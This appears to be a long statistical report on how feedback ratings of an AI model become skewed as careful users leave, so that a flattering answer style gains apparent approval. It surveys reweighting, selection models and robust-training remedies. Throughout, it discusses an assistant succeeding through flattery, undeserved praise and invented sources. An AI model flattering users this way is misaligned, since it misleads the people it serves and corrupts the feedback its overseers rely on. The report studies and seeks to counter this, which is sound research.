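In the A/B test of the two styles, 315 people had left B by month three. B's approval among the original 1,000 would be 74% if all of those people would have approved of it, and 42% if none would have. The same calculation for A gives a range of 51% to 66%. The ranges overlap, so the developer can't tell which style the original users would prefer without more assumptions or data.

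Lo and colleagues describe contacting a random sample of the people who dropped out and offering them a larger reward for answering. If the developer contacted 100 of the 315 dropouts and they all replied, about 41 would approve of B. Weighting their answers to represent all 315 would give an overall approval rate of 55%, the same as on the first day. If only 60 of the 100 replied, the range of possible approval rates for B would still shrink from 32 points to 13.

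Such a survey would also help explain why people left. It could separate people who left after checking the assistant's sources from those who left because they changed jobs, which isn't evidence about the assistant. But people may not clearly remember an assistant they gave up months ago, so it would be better to show them a few answers to judge. The people most annoyed with the company may never reply, whatever it offers.

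### Compare users with a fixed panel

A developer could have a fixed panel judge every version and compare the panel's approval with that of ordinary users. The developer would choose the panel's members in advance and keep them whether or not they liked the outputs. If half the panel were careful and half credulous, it would approve of style B 55% of the time in every month, while approval among users rose from 55% to 67%.

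The two figures may differ from the start, since people may find flattery easier to spot when it is aimed at somebody else, so only a widening gap is cause for alarm. The developer would need time or a large panel to detect the widening. In month three, with 500 panel members and 685 users, the six-point gap would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

A widening gap doesn't prove that users have changed, because panels change too. Members may become harsher with experience, as Arena's regular voters did, and some will quit. To check for this, a developer can mix in a few old answers every month. If the panel's approval of them falls, the panel has become harsher. A random sample of users could judge the same old answers. If their approval rises from month to month, either different people are judging or the same people have changed their standards, since the answers are the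 same.

### Plant errors and see who notices

Approval measures whether people liked an answer. To find out whether they would have noticed a problem, a developer can show raters answers that contain known errors, invented sources or undeserved praise, and record how many of these problems they flag. It could put these answers in separate rating tasks and reveal the errors afterwards. It shouldn't hide them in ordinary conversations, where somebody might act on a wrong drug dose.

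According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a medical journal asked 607 of its peer reviewers to take part in a test and gave them three published trials with nine major errors added. On average, they found 2.6. If people whose job is to look for errors miss most of them, a developer shouldn't expect ordinary users to find nearly all of them. The sign that users have become less critical is a fall in the share they find.

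Suppose careful users flag 80% of planted errors and credulous users flag 20%. Style B's audience would flag 50% in month zero, 42% in month three and 36% in month six. The developer would need about 700 people each month, each judging one flawed answer, to have a good chance of detecting the drop by month three.

Raters also need to see sound answers, because anyone who flags everything will catch every error. A rater who flags 90% of both flawed and sound answers isn't distinguishing between them, despite catching more errors than one who flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. The errors must stay equally hard to spot over time, or an easier set could hide a decline. People who know they are being tested may look harder than they do when they want a quick answer, so the results probably overstate how many errors they would catch in everyday use.

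### How much of a rise in approval is composition?

Once a developer can tell careful users from credulous ones, it can work out how much of a change in approval comes from a different mix of people. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula for this in 1955, to compare the death rates of populations with different mixes of age, sex and race. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate it. For approval, let *s*ₖ be group *k*'s share of the people who rate and *a*ₖ the group's approval, with a prime (′) marking the later values. Then

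change in approval = Σₖ ½(*a*ₖ + *a*′ₖ)(*s*′ₖ − *s*ₖ) + Σₖ ½(*s*ₖ + *s*′ₖ)(*a*′ₖ − *a*ₖ).

The first sum, the composition part, adds up the change in each group's share times the group's average approval over the two periods. The second sum, the change-of-view part, adds up the change in each group's approval times its average share.

In the example of the two styles, careful users fell from 50% to 26% of the audience in six months. Their approval stayed at 30%, and credulous users' approval stayed at 80%. The careful group's smaller share lowers overall approval by 7.1 points and the credulous group's larger share raises it by 19.0, for a net rise of 11.9 points. The second sum is zero because neither group's approval changed, so the entire rise from 55% to 67% comes from the change in the audience's composition.

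If the developer had also improved B, so that 40% of careful users approved of it by month six, overall approval would have risen by 14.5 points. Of these, 10.7 would have come from the change in composition and 3.8 from careful users judging B to be better. The formula doesn't separate the reasons a group's approval changed, so if credulous users' approval rose because the assistant had learned to flatter them better, that would also count as a change of view.

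### Why age and education are poor substitutes

The formula's accuracy depends on how well the groups separate careful users from credulous ones. Suppose a test of carefulness puts 80% of careful users and 80% of credulous users in the right group. The developer would then attribute only 4 of the 12 points to composition and the other 8 to a change of view. Approval would seem to rise in both groups, because careful users would be leaving each of them. If the developer grouped people by something unrelated to carefulness, such as their birthday, the composition part would be zero and all 12 points would seem to come from users growing fonder of style B.

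Age, occupation and education probably indicate how careful someone is better than birthdays do, but they may not sort people correctly 80% of the time. A single label such as "has a degree" also can't show how someone's carefulness varies from task to task. A developer can measure carefulness in a given field directly by planting errors in answers and recording the share that each person catches. Each person needs to see several flawed answers, since one catch could be luck.

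A developer should also measure how careful people are before they try the version it wants to test. In a Bing experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, the designers divided users by whether they had seen a certain kind of extra link. Visits per user rose in both groups but not overall. The new version had shown the links to fewer people, and some users had moved from the group that saw them to the group that didn't. Those users were less active than the first group's average but more active than the second's, so moving them raised both averages. An assistant's developer would make the same mistake if it defined careful users as those who complained about the new version. If that version made its errors harder to notice, some careful users wouldn't complain and would be counted as credulous, even though they were as careful as before.

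### What if the developer can't keep the records?

Audience sorting may take a long time to show up. When careful users' monthly retention was only two points below credulous users', style B took twenty months to overtake style A. Early usage can even suggest the opposite of the long-term result. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, note that worse search results make people search more at first and abandon the search engine later.

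Following the same people for that long would let a developer separate changes in who is rating from changes in their views, without labelling anyone as careful. It could check how the people who remain in month six rated B at the start. In the example, 67% of them already approved of it then, so their views haven't changed. But this requires linking each person's ratings over many months, which may conflict with privacy rules or a promise to delete data. A company that has deleted old conversations also can't have a panel judge them later.

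People who use an assistant without an account are even harder to track. A website usually recognises them by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so someone who deletes it looks like one user leaving and another arriving. If careful people delete cookies more often than others, the developer will overestimate how many of them have left.

Kitagawa's formula needs much less data. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, it works with group totals, so researchers can use it without records about individuals. A developer could show planted errors to a new random sample of users every month, keep only each group's size and approval, and delete the rest. But it could then no longer tell whether careful users had left or had stayed and stopped checking. If an assistant is usually right, some users will probably check it less over time, and the monthly totals would look the same as if careful users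 had quit and credulous ones had replaced them.

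## Can the remaining ratings be reweighted to represent everyone?

If careful users rate answers less often than credulous ones, a developer can give more weight to each careful user's ratings to make up for the missing ones. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people answer a survey. The method works well if the developer knows how likely each kind of user is to give a rating. Developers usually don't know this for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and several recent papers try to estimate those probabilities from the ratings themselves.

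### Dividing by the chance of a rating

A user's propensity is the probability that they give a rating. Inverse propensity weighting, which *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, divides each rating by the propensity of the person who gave it:

estimated approval = (1/*N*) · Σ *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

Here *N* is the number of users, and the sum covers only those who rated. For user *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and *p*ᵢ is their propensity. Someone with a propensity of 2% has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in the data and counts 50 times if they do, so on average they count once, like everyone else.

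In the earlier style B example, 30% of the 500 careful users and 80% of the 500 credulous users approve. Suppose careful users rate 2% of the time and credulous users 10%.

| | Careful users | Credulous users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ratings | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Thumbs-ups | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Weight of each rating | 50 | 10 | |
| Thumbs-ups after weighting | 150 | 400 | 550 |

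The raw average is 43 out of 60, or about 72%. The weighted average is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, which matches the true figure.

Post-stratification is a slightly different method that gives the same answer. The developer works out approval within each group, then combines the groups according to their known sizes, so half of 30% plus half of 80% gives 55%. This method is less sensitive to chance variation in how many people from each group rate. If only seven careful users happened to rate and two of them approved, the weighting formula would give 50%, because the weights would add up to 850 instead of 1,000. Post-stratification would give 54%.

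Post-stratification becomes impractical when adjusting for many characteristics, since five characteristics with four levels each make 1,024 groups. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, treats propensity weighting as a continuous extension of post-stratification. A model estimates each person's propensity from all their characteristics at once, so the method doesn't need people in every group. But including many characteristics can make the weights erratic.

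### When ten ratings carry half the weight

In the example, the ten careful ratings count as much as the fifty credulous ones. If one more of the ten careful users had clicked thumbs-up, perhaps by accident, the estimate would have risen by five points, whereas one more thumbs-up among the fifty credulous users would have raised it by one. The estimate's margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the developer would need roughly nine times as many ratings to reduce it to five. The raw average is wrong by 17 points, so weighting is only just worth doing here.

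The reweighted estimate becomes less reliable as careful users rate less often. If they rated 0.2% of the time, the developer could expect one careful rating, with a weight of 500. The estimate would then be 40% or 90%, depending on which button that person clicked.

If no careful users rate at all, reweighting can't help, because there are no ratings from them to weight. The formula gives 40%, as if every careful user had disapproved. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of users gives 80%, as if careful users approved at the same rate as credulous users. The data can only establish that approval is between 40% and 90%. For this reason, *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists as its first assumption that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part.

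A developer can also cap the weights. If each careful rating counted 25 times instead of 50, and the developer divided by the total weight, the estimate would be 63%. One careful rating would move it by about three points instead of five. The cap makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias.

### What recommender systems learned

Companies that recommend films and songs met this problem long before chatbots existed, because people mostly rate what they like. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Recommendations as Treatments* how badly this can mislead a company comparing two recommenders. They filled in a complete table of film ratings, revealed about 5% of it in a pattern that resembled real rating habits, and scored several sets of predictions.

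One set of predicted ratings gave five stars to some one-star films. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, so its true error was only about a quarter as large. But on the visible ratings, the first set appeared about 16 times more accurate, because people rarely rated the films it got wrong. Propensity weighting recovered both true errors almost exactly. Style B's ratings are similarly inflated when the people who notice its mistakes seldom rate it.

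In that test the researchers set the propensities themselves. They also tried real data, for which they had to estimate the propensities. One dataset had more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users of a Yahoo music service had chosen themselves, and ratings from 5,400 users who each judged ten songs picked at random. The researchers used about 2,700 of the random ratings to estimate how strongly a person's opinion of a song affected the chance of their rating it. Training with the resulting weights almost halved the average squared error on the remaining random ratings, from 1.89 to 0.99.

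For the second dataset, 290 online workers shopped for a coat. The researchers estimated propensities without random ratings, from characteristics such as age, gender and the type of coat. The improvement was much smaller, from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in too many ways to credit the random ratings with the whole gap, but the Yahoo method had the advantage that it could correct for the effect of people's opinions on whether they rated, while the coat method could correct only for recorded characteristics.

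Other services have used similar weights. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) trains a search engine on clicks, after using a small experiment with randomised rankings to measure how much more often people click on results in some positions than in others. *USM* (2024) describes a video service that predicts which viewers will answer its surveys, so that it can give more weight to the types of viewer less likely to answer. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) compared survey respondents with a control group representing all readers, and estimated each respondent's propensity to answer from details such as country, time of day and browsing behaviour.

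An assistant's developer could copy the Wikipedia method and compare users who click the thumbs with all current users. It could also estimate each person's propensity to rate from their own history, without knowing whether they are careful. Someone who has seen 500 answers and rated ten has a propensity of about 2%. But most people leave too short a record for this estimate. After 20 answers, about two-thirds of users who rate 2% of the time will not have rated anything, so the developer can't distinguish them from users who never will.

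### What if nobody knows who is careful?

If the developer in the example knows only that 60 of its 1,000 users gave a rating, it has to assign everyone a propensity of 6%. All the ratings then get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 72%.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, derived the size of this error. Let *o* be 1 if a person rates and 0 if not, and let *p* be the propensity that the developer calculates from recorded characteristics. Applied to approval, their formula is

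error = Cov((*o* − *p*)/*p*, *y*),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Careful users rate two-thirds less often than the assumed 6%, and their approval is 25 points below the average. Credulous users rate two-thirds more often, and their approval is 25 points above it. Two-thirds of 25 is 16.7 points, exactly the difference between 55% and the raw average.

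Statisticians call carefulness an unobserved confounder because it affects both a person's opinion and their chance of recording it, and the developer can't see it. A rough measure of carefulness allows only a limited correction. If a test puts 80% of each group in the right category, weighting by category lowers the estimate only from 72% to 68%.

Some methods add a second model that predicts the missing opinions. Statisticians call them doubly robust because they give the right answer on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. But Li and colleagues proved that these methods are still biased when there is an unobserved confounder. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either, and can make the estimate worse. In a simulation in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, the error of a weighted estimate based on a faulty propensity model grew with the sample size. With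 more people, the model is more likely to give one of them a propensity far too close to zero, which gives that person's rating an enormous weight.

Li and colleagues propose collecting a few ratings at random and reweighting the rest until the two sets agree. In the example, if random invitations had shown that approval was 55%, the developer could make each thumbs-down count about twice as much as each thumbs-up. This would correct the average but still misrepresent why people disapprove. Ten of the 17 thumbs-downs came from credulous users, although careful users make up 350 of the 450 people who actually disapprove. A reward model trained on the adjusted data would still learn mainly what credulous users dislike.

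### The same ratings fit many levels of approval

Even a clever model could not infer the propensities from the ratings alone. The developer has two useful numbers, 43 thumbs-ups and 17 thumbs-downs from 1,000 users, but three unknowns: how many users approve, how often those who approve give a rating, and how often those who disapprove do. Each row of this table would produce the same 60 ratings.

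| Users who approve | Approvers who rate | Disapprovers who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 2% |
| 55% | 8% | 4% |
| 72% | 6% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 17% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Even with a million users, the developer would have 43,000 thumbs-ups and 17,000 thumbs-downs, and all four rows would still fit those counts. Only outside information about how people rate can rule any of them out.

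In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method that gets some of this information from how response varies. One equation predicts whether a person responds, and another predicts the outcome of interest. Both leave something unexplained, and Heckman's model estimates the correlation ρ between the two unexplained parts. The average outcome among people who respond is then

predicted outcome + ρσλ,

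where σ is the spread of the unexplained part of the outcome, and λ is larger when people with those characteristics seldom respond. If ρ is positive, people who respond have higher outcomes than otherwise similar people who don't. Heckman designed this for quantities such as wages, so thumbs would need an adapted version.

In practice, Heckman's model needs something that changes whether people respond without changing their opinions. A developer could show a larger rating button to randomly chosen users. Suppose it raised the response rate from 2% to 6% among careful users and from 10% to 15% among credulous users. Approval among those who rated would fall from 72% to 66%, which would suggest that people who need more encouragement to rate are harder to please. The model extends this trend to people who wouldn't respond to either button. It assumes that the unexplained variation in responses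 and opinions follows a bell curve, which nobody can check for people who never respond.

### The Cisco study

In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested whether a developer could recover an assistant's true quality from sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using rough knowledge about rating habits. Their method has three steps. The first groups conversations by topic. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compresses these lists, and looks for dense clusters among them.

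The second step is a two-stage Bayesian model, which starts from prior assumptions about unknown quantities and updates them with data. The first stage estimates how often conversations in each topic receive a rating, and the second estimates what share of the ratings are positive. For topics with few ratings, the model also uses data from other topics, so that three thumbs-ups received by chance don't lead to an estimate of perfect quality.

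The third step averages the topics' estimated quality, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. This is post-stratification, with topics as the groups. Its basic form assumes that, within a topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers.

The researchers then built a version without that assumption. It has separate response rates for good and bad answers, and two loose priors keep those rates within a plausible range. One prior is centered on people rating about 7% of good answers, and the other on their rating bad answers about two and a half times as often. Neither prior includes an assumption about how good the assistant is.

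To check their results against the true quality of answers, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. They sampled 5,000 prompts and counted answers scoring 7 or more as good. They dropped nearly half the prompts because these fitted no cluster, which left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. According to the paper, 62.5% of answers were good.

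The researchers then hid most of the labels. In each topic, simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers. They rated bad answers more often, by a factor that varied by topic. The researchers changed the maximum factor between tests. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true quality, in percentage points.

| Maximum factor for bad answers | Raw average | Propensity weighting by topic | Model with priors on response rates |
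|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model with priors was off by 4 to 13 points throughout. The paper's abstract puts the raw average's error at 25 to 43 points, but the errors in its table start at 2.5 points. When good and bad answers were equally likely to get a rating, the priors were wrong, and the model did much worse than the raw average.

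At a maximum factor of 10, the four versions of the model without informative priors misestimated quality by 22 to 33 points. Three estimated it at 30% to 37%, and the fourth at 85%. The basic version predicted the visible ratings almost as well as the version with priors, but its quality estimate was off by 26 points. A developer therefore can't find the right model by checking which one best fits the visible ratings.

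The researchers also repeated the test 50 times at this setting with new random response rates. The model's 95% intervals contained the true quality every time, but were typically about 40 points wide. Although that width fairly reflects the uncertainty, a developer could hardly use such intervals to choose between styles A and B, whose true approval differs by five points.

The test also favored the priors, because their 7% response rate exactly matched the simulator's average. For a real product, the researchers suggest taking the thumbs counts from a dashboard and initially assuming that half the answers are good. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, this implies that people rate about 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The researchers argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb an error in the starting assumption. But a developer who applied those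 two rates to the same dashboard figures would always find that half the answers were good, regardless of the true share. The priors have to come from a period or source in which someone has measured quality independently.

The direction of the second prior matters most for audience sorting. In the worked example, dissatisfied users rate about half as often as satisfied ones. If the developer assumed, as Morandi and Viswanathan do, that dissatisfied users rated two and a half times as often, its adjustment would raise the estimate from 72% to 86%, further from the true 55%.

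The topic of a question also can't substitute for knowing who rated the answer. Suppose careful users give 80% of the ratings on medical answers but only 20% of those on travel answers. Style B would then get 40% approval for medicine and 70% for travel, even if each kind of user reacted to it the same way on both subjects. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to score B higher on travel questions, although only the mix of raters differs. To separate the effect of the topic from the effect of who is rating, the developer would need ratings from both kinds of user on both subjects.

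### Learning from clicks and copies

Two papers from March 2026, both with Hao Wang as first author, apply these corrections to training reward models. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes, which can be both mistaken and unrepresentative. A reward model is trained to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the feedback. *CausalRM* changes this loss in two ways.

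The first change allows for mistaken feedback by modelling how the errors arise. As a simple example, suppose 80% of people like an answer and 10% of all clicks hit the wrong button. The developer would see 74% thumbs-ups, and could calculate the original 80% if it knew the error rate. The second change divides each example's loss by the estimated probability that a user would give feedback on that answer, as the formula at the start of this section does with each rating. Models trained with the new reward models improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests.

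Correcting mistaken clicks doesn't correct for credulity, because a user who believes an invented source is real gives the thumbs-up intentionally.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the developer sees only positive signals. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or may have been satisfied just to read it. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy depends on two things the developer can't see: whether the user liked the answer, and whether they are the kind of user who copies an answer they like in that situation.

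Every answer that nobody copied could therefore belong to any of three groups: liked by someone who doesn't copy, disliked by someone who would have copied a good answer, or disliked by someone who doesn't copy. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each. Suppose it currently believes that an answer has a 60% chance of being good enough to like and that the user had a 50% chance of acting. Ignoring a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

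0.6 · (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.6 · 0.5) = 0.3/0.7,

or about 43%. In the loss, the answer then counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked. Training on these fractions changes both estimates, which change the fractions in turn, and the process repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the groups are correct. That condition is hard to meet because it raises the identification problem in another form. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, we can't tell from the copies alone whether they like 60% and act on half of those, or like all of them and act on 30%.

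The tests used three public datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had a label for every answer. The researchers simulated copying by hiding most of the labels, then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
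| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as dislike, a change the best rival methods also made. ImplicitRM had the lowest average absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its advantage over the simplest method was greatest when few satisfied users acted, as is usual for a deployed assistant. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards from the PKU-SafeRLHF data scored 0.93 on HarmBench, compared with 0.84 for the simplest method and 0.91 for the best rival.

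These results show that the correction works when people's behaviour matches its assumptions. ImplicitRM takes the prompt and the answer as input but not who is reading, so it can't account for two people who see the same answer but differ both in what they like and in how often they copy. It also assumes that a copy means approval. In the safety tests, a simulated user "liked" an answer because the dataset rated it as safe, but a real user might well copy a dangerous answer because they wanted it.

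Even a perfect correction of this kind would only recover approval among all users, which doesn't measure accuracy. In the worked example, more than two-thirds of style B's true approval comes from credulous users.

### Ratings can't stand in for people who left

Most of these methods correct for which of the remaining users give ratings. The weights in the Wikipedia survey make its respondents resemble current readers, not people who gave up on Wikipedia. Morandi and Viswanathan likewise average over the conversations that take place, so a user who leaves is missing from both the ratings and the set of conversations they are meant to represent.

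In the two-style example, 131 careful and 368 credulous users of B remain after six months. If careful users rate at 2% and credulous users at 10%, the developer can expect about three ratings from careful users and 37 from credulous ones, with an average approval of 77%. Weighting the ratings to correct perfectly for who rates would lower the average only to 67%, well above the original 55%.

To represent the original thousand, the developer would have to weight each rating by one divided by the chance that such a user both stayed and rated. For a careful user this chance is 26% times 2%, or about 0.5%, so each of the three careful ratings would count roughly 190 times. Each credulous rating would count about 14 times. The developer would also need a record of who was there at the start and which of them were careful.

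Even then, the calculation assumes that careful users who stayed think like those who left. This is true by construction in the two-style example, but in reality the ones who stayed probably minded B less. If half of the remaining careful users approved of B, instead of 30%, the fully weighted estimate would be 65%, and no one could tell from the ratings that it was ten points too high.

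## What changes to collection and training keep critical judgement in the loop?

Once most careful users have left or stopped rating, any statistical correction has to use a handful of ratings to represent hundreds of people. A developer can avoid this by collecting careful people's judgements whether or not they like the assistant, and by training in ways that keep the largest group of raters from deciding everything. Most remedies come from work on related problems, such as online reviews and autocomplete, and we lack a direct test of whether they keep careful users in an assistant's audience.

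### Paying people to judge

A paid fixed panel can supply training data as well as measure approval, and former users may be the most valuable people to recruit for it. Of the 315 people who had left style B by month three, 77% (244) were careful, compared with 37% of those who remained. The developer could therefore hear from many careful people by inviting former users, without testing anyone's carefulness. People also leave real audiences for reasons unrelated to carefulness, so the difference would probably be smaller in practice.

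Research on reviews suggests that paying reviewers brings in different opinions. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) found that online workers who could choose whether to review their employer gave different reviews from those who had to. Relatively high pay reduced the difference, as did a reminder that reviews help others.

Fradkin and Holtz tested offering Airbnb guests payment for reviews, according to INFORMS's *Study Using Airbnb Data Sheds Light on Whether Incentivizing Customer Reviews Makes a Difference* (2023). The offer produced more reviews, and the extra ones tended to be more negative, which suggests that guests who would otherwise have stayed silent were less happy than those who volunteered. But the extra reviews had no effect on nights sold or revenue. Collecting criticism doesn't guarantee that anything changes, so an assistant's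 developer would also have to put it into the training data.

Volunteers are a poor substitute for a paid panel. People who join an opt-in testing phase like the one OpenAI planned could be unusually critical or devoted, and they don't include anyone who has stopped using ChatGPT. Inviting a random sample of current and former users, and paying those who take part, would avoid much of this problem.

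*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking the same people to judge later. Someone who asks an assistant what to buy would normally rate the advice immediately. Under this method, they first choose a product, learn from a simulation whether it meets their needs, and then give a rating. A person who can't spot an unsupported claim about a television may still notice that it lacks the feature they wanted, so even credulous users could give useful ratings. The method works best when the outcome appears quickly or is easy to simulate. It is harder to apply to pension advice, because few people could tell within a week whether the advice was good.

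### Reserving places for people who catch errors

A developer can also guarantee careful people a minimum share of the judgements it trains on, but that share has to be large enough to change the result. A beats B only when careful users give more than 40% of the ratings. In month six, raising their share from 26% to 30% would still leave B ahead, by 65% to 60%.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the developer states openly what share of a jury each kind of rater makes up. The system learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of whom caught most of the errors in a test. The system fills the seats at random with raters who fit the description, predicts their verdicts, repeats this with many juries and reports a typical result.

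Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to design juries for deciding whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset, and changed 14% of the decisions. The researchers' system predicted these jurors' ratings with about 40% less error than a standard model, which makes the same prediction for everyone.

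This method could preserve the views of people who have left, because it can still predict the ratings of anyone who rated enough items before leaving. But those predictions would become less reliable as the assistant changed. For example, someone who quit in 2025 over clumsy compliments would never have rated a later version's subtler flattery. Also, the experiment dealt with offensive comments, so it doesn't show how well a model could predict who would notice a factual mistake.

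### Training for the worst-off group

Reserved places require the developer to know who is careful. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a way to protect a small group without knowing who belongs to it. Instead of minimising the average loss over the people in the data, distributionally robust optimisation considers every mixture of people within a certain distance of the observed one, finds the mixture with the highest average loss, and minimises that loss. In symbols, it minimises

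max over *Q* of the average loss under *Q*, where distance(*Q*, *P*) ≤ *r*.

Here *P* is the observed mixture, *Q* is an alternative, and *r* is the radius, the greatest distance allowed between them. Each example's weight *w* is its share of *Q* divided by its share of *P*. The distance is the average of (*w* − 1)² over the observed data.

To protect any group that makes up at least a given share of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at (1/share − 1)². For a group of 20%, the radius is (5 − 1)², or 16, which is cautious. A mixture made up only of that group gives each member a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0, so the distance is 0.2 · 4² + 0.8 · 1² = 4. A radius of 16 would cover even a mixture drawn entirely from 6% of the audience.

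The method can drive away many users when people want opposite things. In the earlier model, one group wants the answer +1 and the other wants −1. If the first group makes up 80% of the audience, ordinary training settles on 0.6, which keeps 85% of the larger group and 8% of the smaller one. Robust training settles on 0, which keeps 37% of each. This prevents the smaller group from disappearing, but the share of all users who stay falls from 70% to 37%. A company that watched only its total number of users would probably switch back to ordinary training.

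The trade-off is smaller when one setting suits both groups, as in the researchers' classifier simulation, where the robust method prevented the collapse and held accuracy at about 80%. Even when one group had shrunk to 1% of the data, accuracy for its members was about 75%. No method can help a group that has vanished from the data, so a developer would need to start using the robust method before its careful users had left.

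In the experiment where online workers retyped tweets with autocomplete, robust training raised simulated retention in the African-American English group from about 70% to 85%, and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. Both measures fell only slightly for Standard American English. The researchers used simple systems that predicted each word from the one before, and trained them on 366,361 tweets, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the data.

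These results are encouraging, but the researchers assigned workers tweets in a dialect the workers may not have spoken. The workers' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, a difference the training loss didn't capture. A developer would face a similar problem if it minimised an assistant's factual errors while careful users were leaving because of the assistant's flattery.

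### When the angriest raters count most

In practice, robust training sets a threshold, ignores every example with a loss below it, and weights the others by how far they exceed it. With a threshold of 1, a satisfied user with a loss of 0.5 has no influence. A careful critic with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 1, and a furious user with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 3. The furious user might be a troll, or a person the assistant refused to help build a weapon. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary's data can easily look like data from a minority group.

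Bad examples can harm robust training more than ordinary training. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied robust training to 5,049 records used to predict whether people would reoffend. It did worse than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated. It became stable when they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels in the cleaned data then seriously harmed robust training but barely affected ordinary training.

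One method discards the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at every step and applies robust training to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on large datasets. For an assistant, though, the discarded ratings could include those the developer most needs. If trolls gave 3% of the ratings and the developer discarded the 10% with the highest losses, at least seven in ten of the discarded ratings would come from other people, perhaps including careful users who disagreed sharply with the majority.

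Thumbs data pose a further problem because they don't show how strongly someone feels. In month six, 33% of B's remaining users disapprove of B, and 40% would disapprove of A. A method without group labels gives extra weight to people who disapprove, so with a small radius A still looks worse than B. With a radius of 16, both look as bad as possible, because the worst mixture consists entirely of people who disapprove. If the developer knew which users were careful, it could see that the less satisfied group approves of B only 30% of the time, compared with 60% for A.

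Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses it in training to prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from those in the data. *DARC* (2026) uses it after training to choose between a model's possible answers, favouring those with a high average score and little disagreement. With B's audience in month six, even a modest penalty for disagreement between careful and credulous users would change the choice to A. A penalty for disagreement between individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not, because people are more evenly divided over A.

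### Can a developer find its reliable raters?

Instead of giving more weight to unhappy ratings, a developer can give more weight to reliable people. Cai and Li estimate reliability by showing users pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If μ is the share of people who prefer the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness η chooses that answer with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

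Suppose μ is 80%. Someone who chooses the stronger model 80% of the time gets an attentiveness of 1. Choosing it 65% of the time gives 0.5, and choosing it half the time gives 0, because the person could be clicking at random. An algorithm estimates everyone's attentiveness from their past choices, and the developer trains only on choices from the people who score highest.

Cai and Li tested the effect of filtering out less attentive users with 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either all the choices or only those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by between one and six percentage points in the four main tests. It didn't change the win rate when both answers in a choice came from the same model, because attentive and random users then look alike.

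This filter scores users' attentiveness by whether they agree with the majority, which catches random clicking but could also remove careful users. Suppose careful users prefer model B's answer to model A's 30% of the time and credulous users prefer it 80% of the time. By month six, B wins 67% of comparisons, so it looks like the stronger model. The credulous users agree with the majority and get the highest attentiveness score, while the careful users get zero. The developer would then train only on the credulous users' judgements.

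Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons. If those experts preferred A 70% of the time, the scores would reverse and the careful users would stay. But those few dozen comparisons would then exclude three-quarters of the audience, so the choice of experts would matter a great deal.

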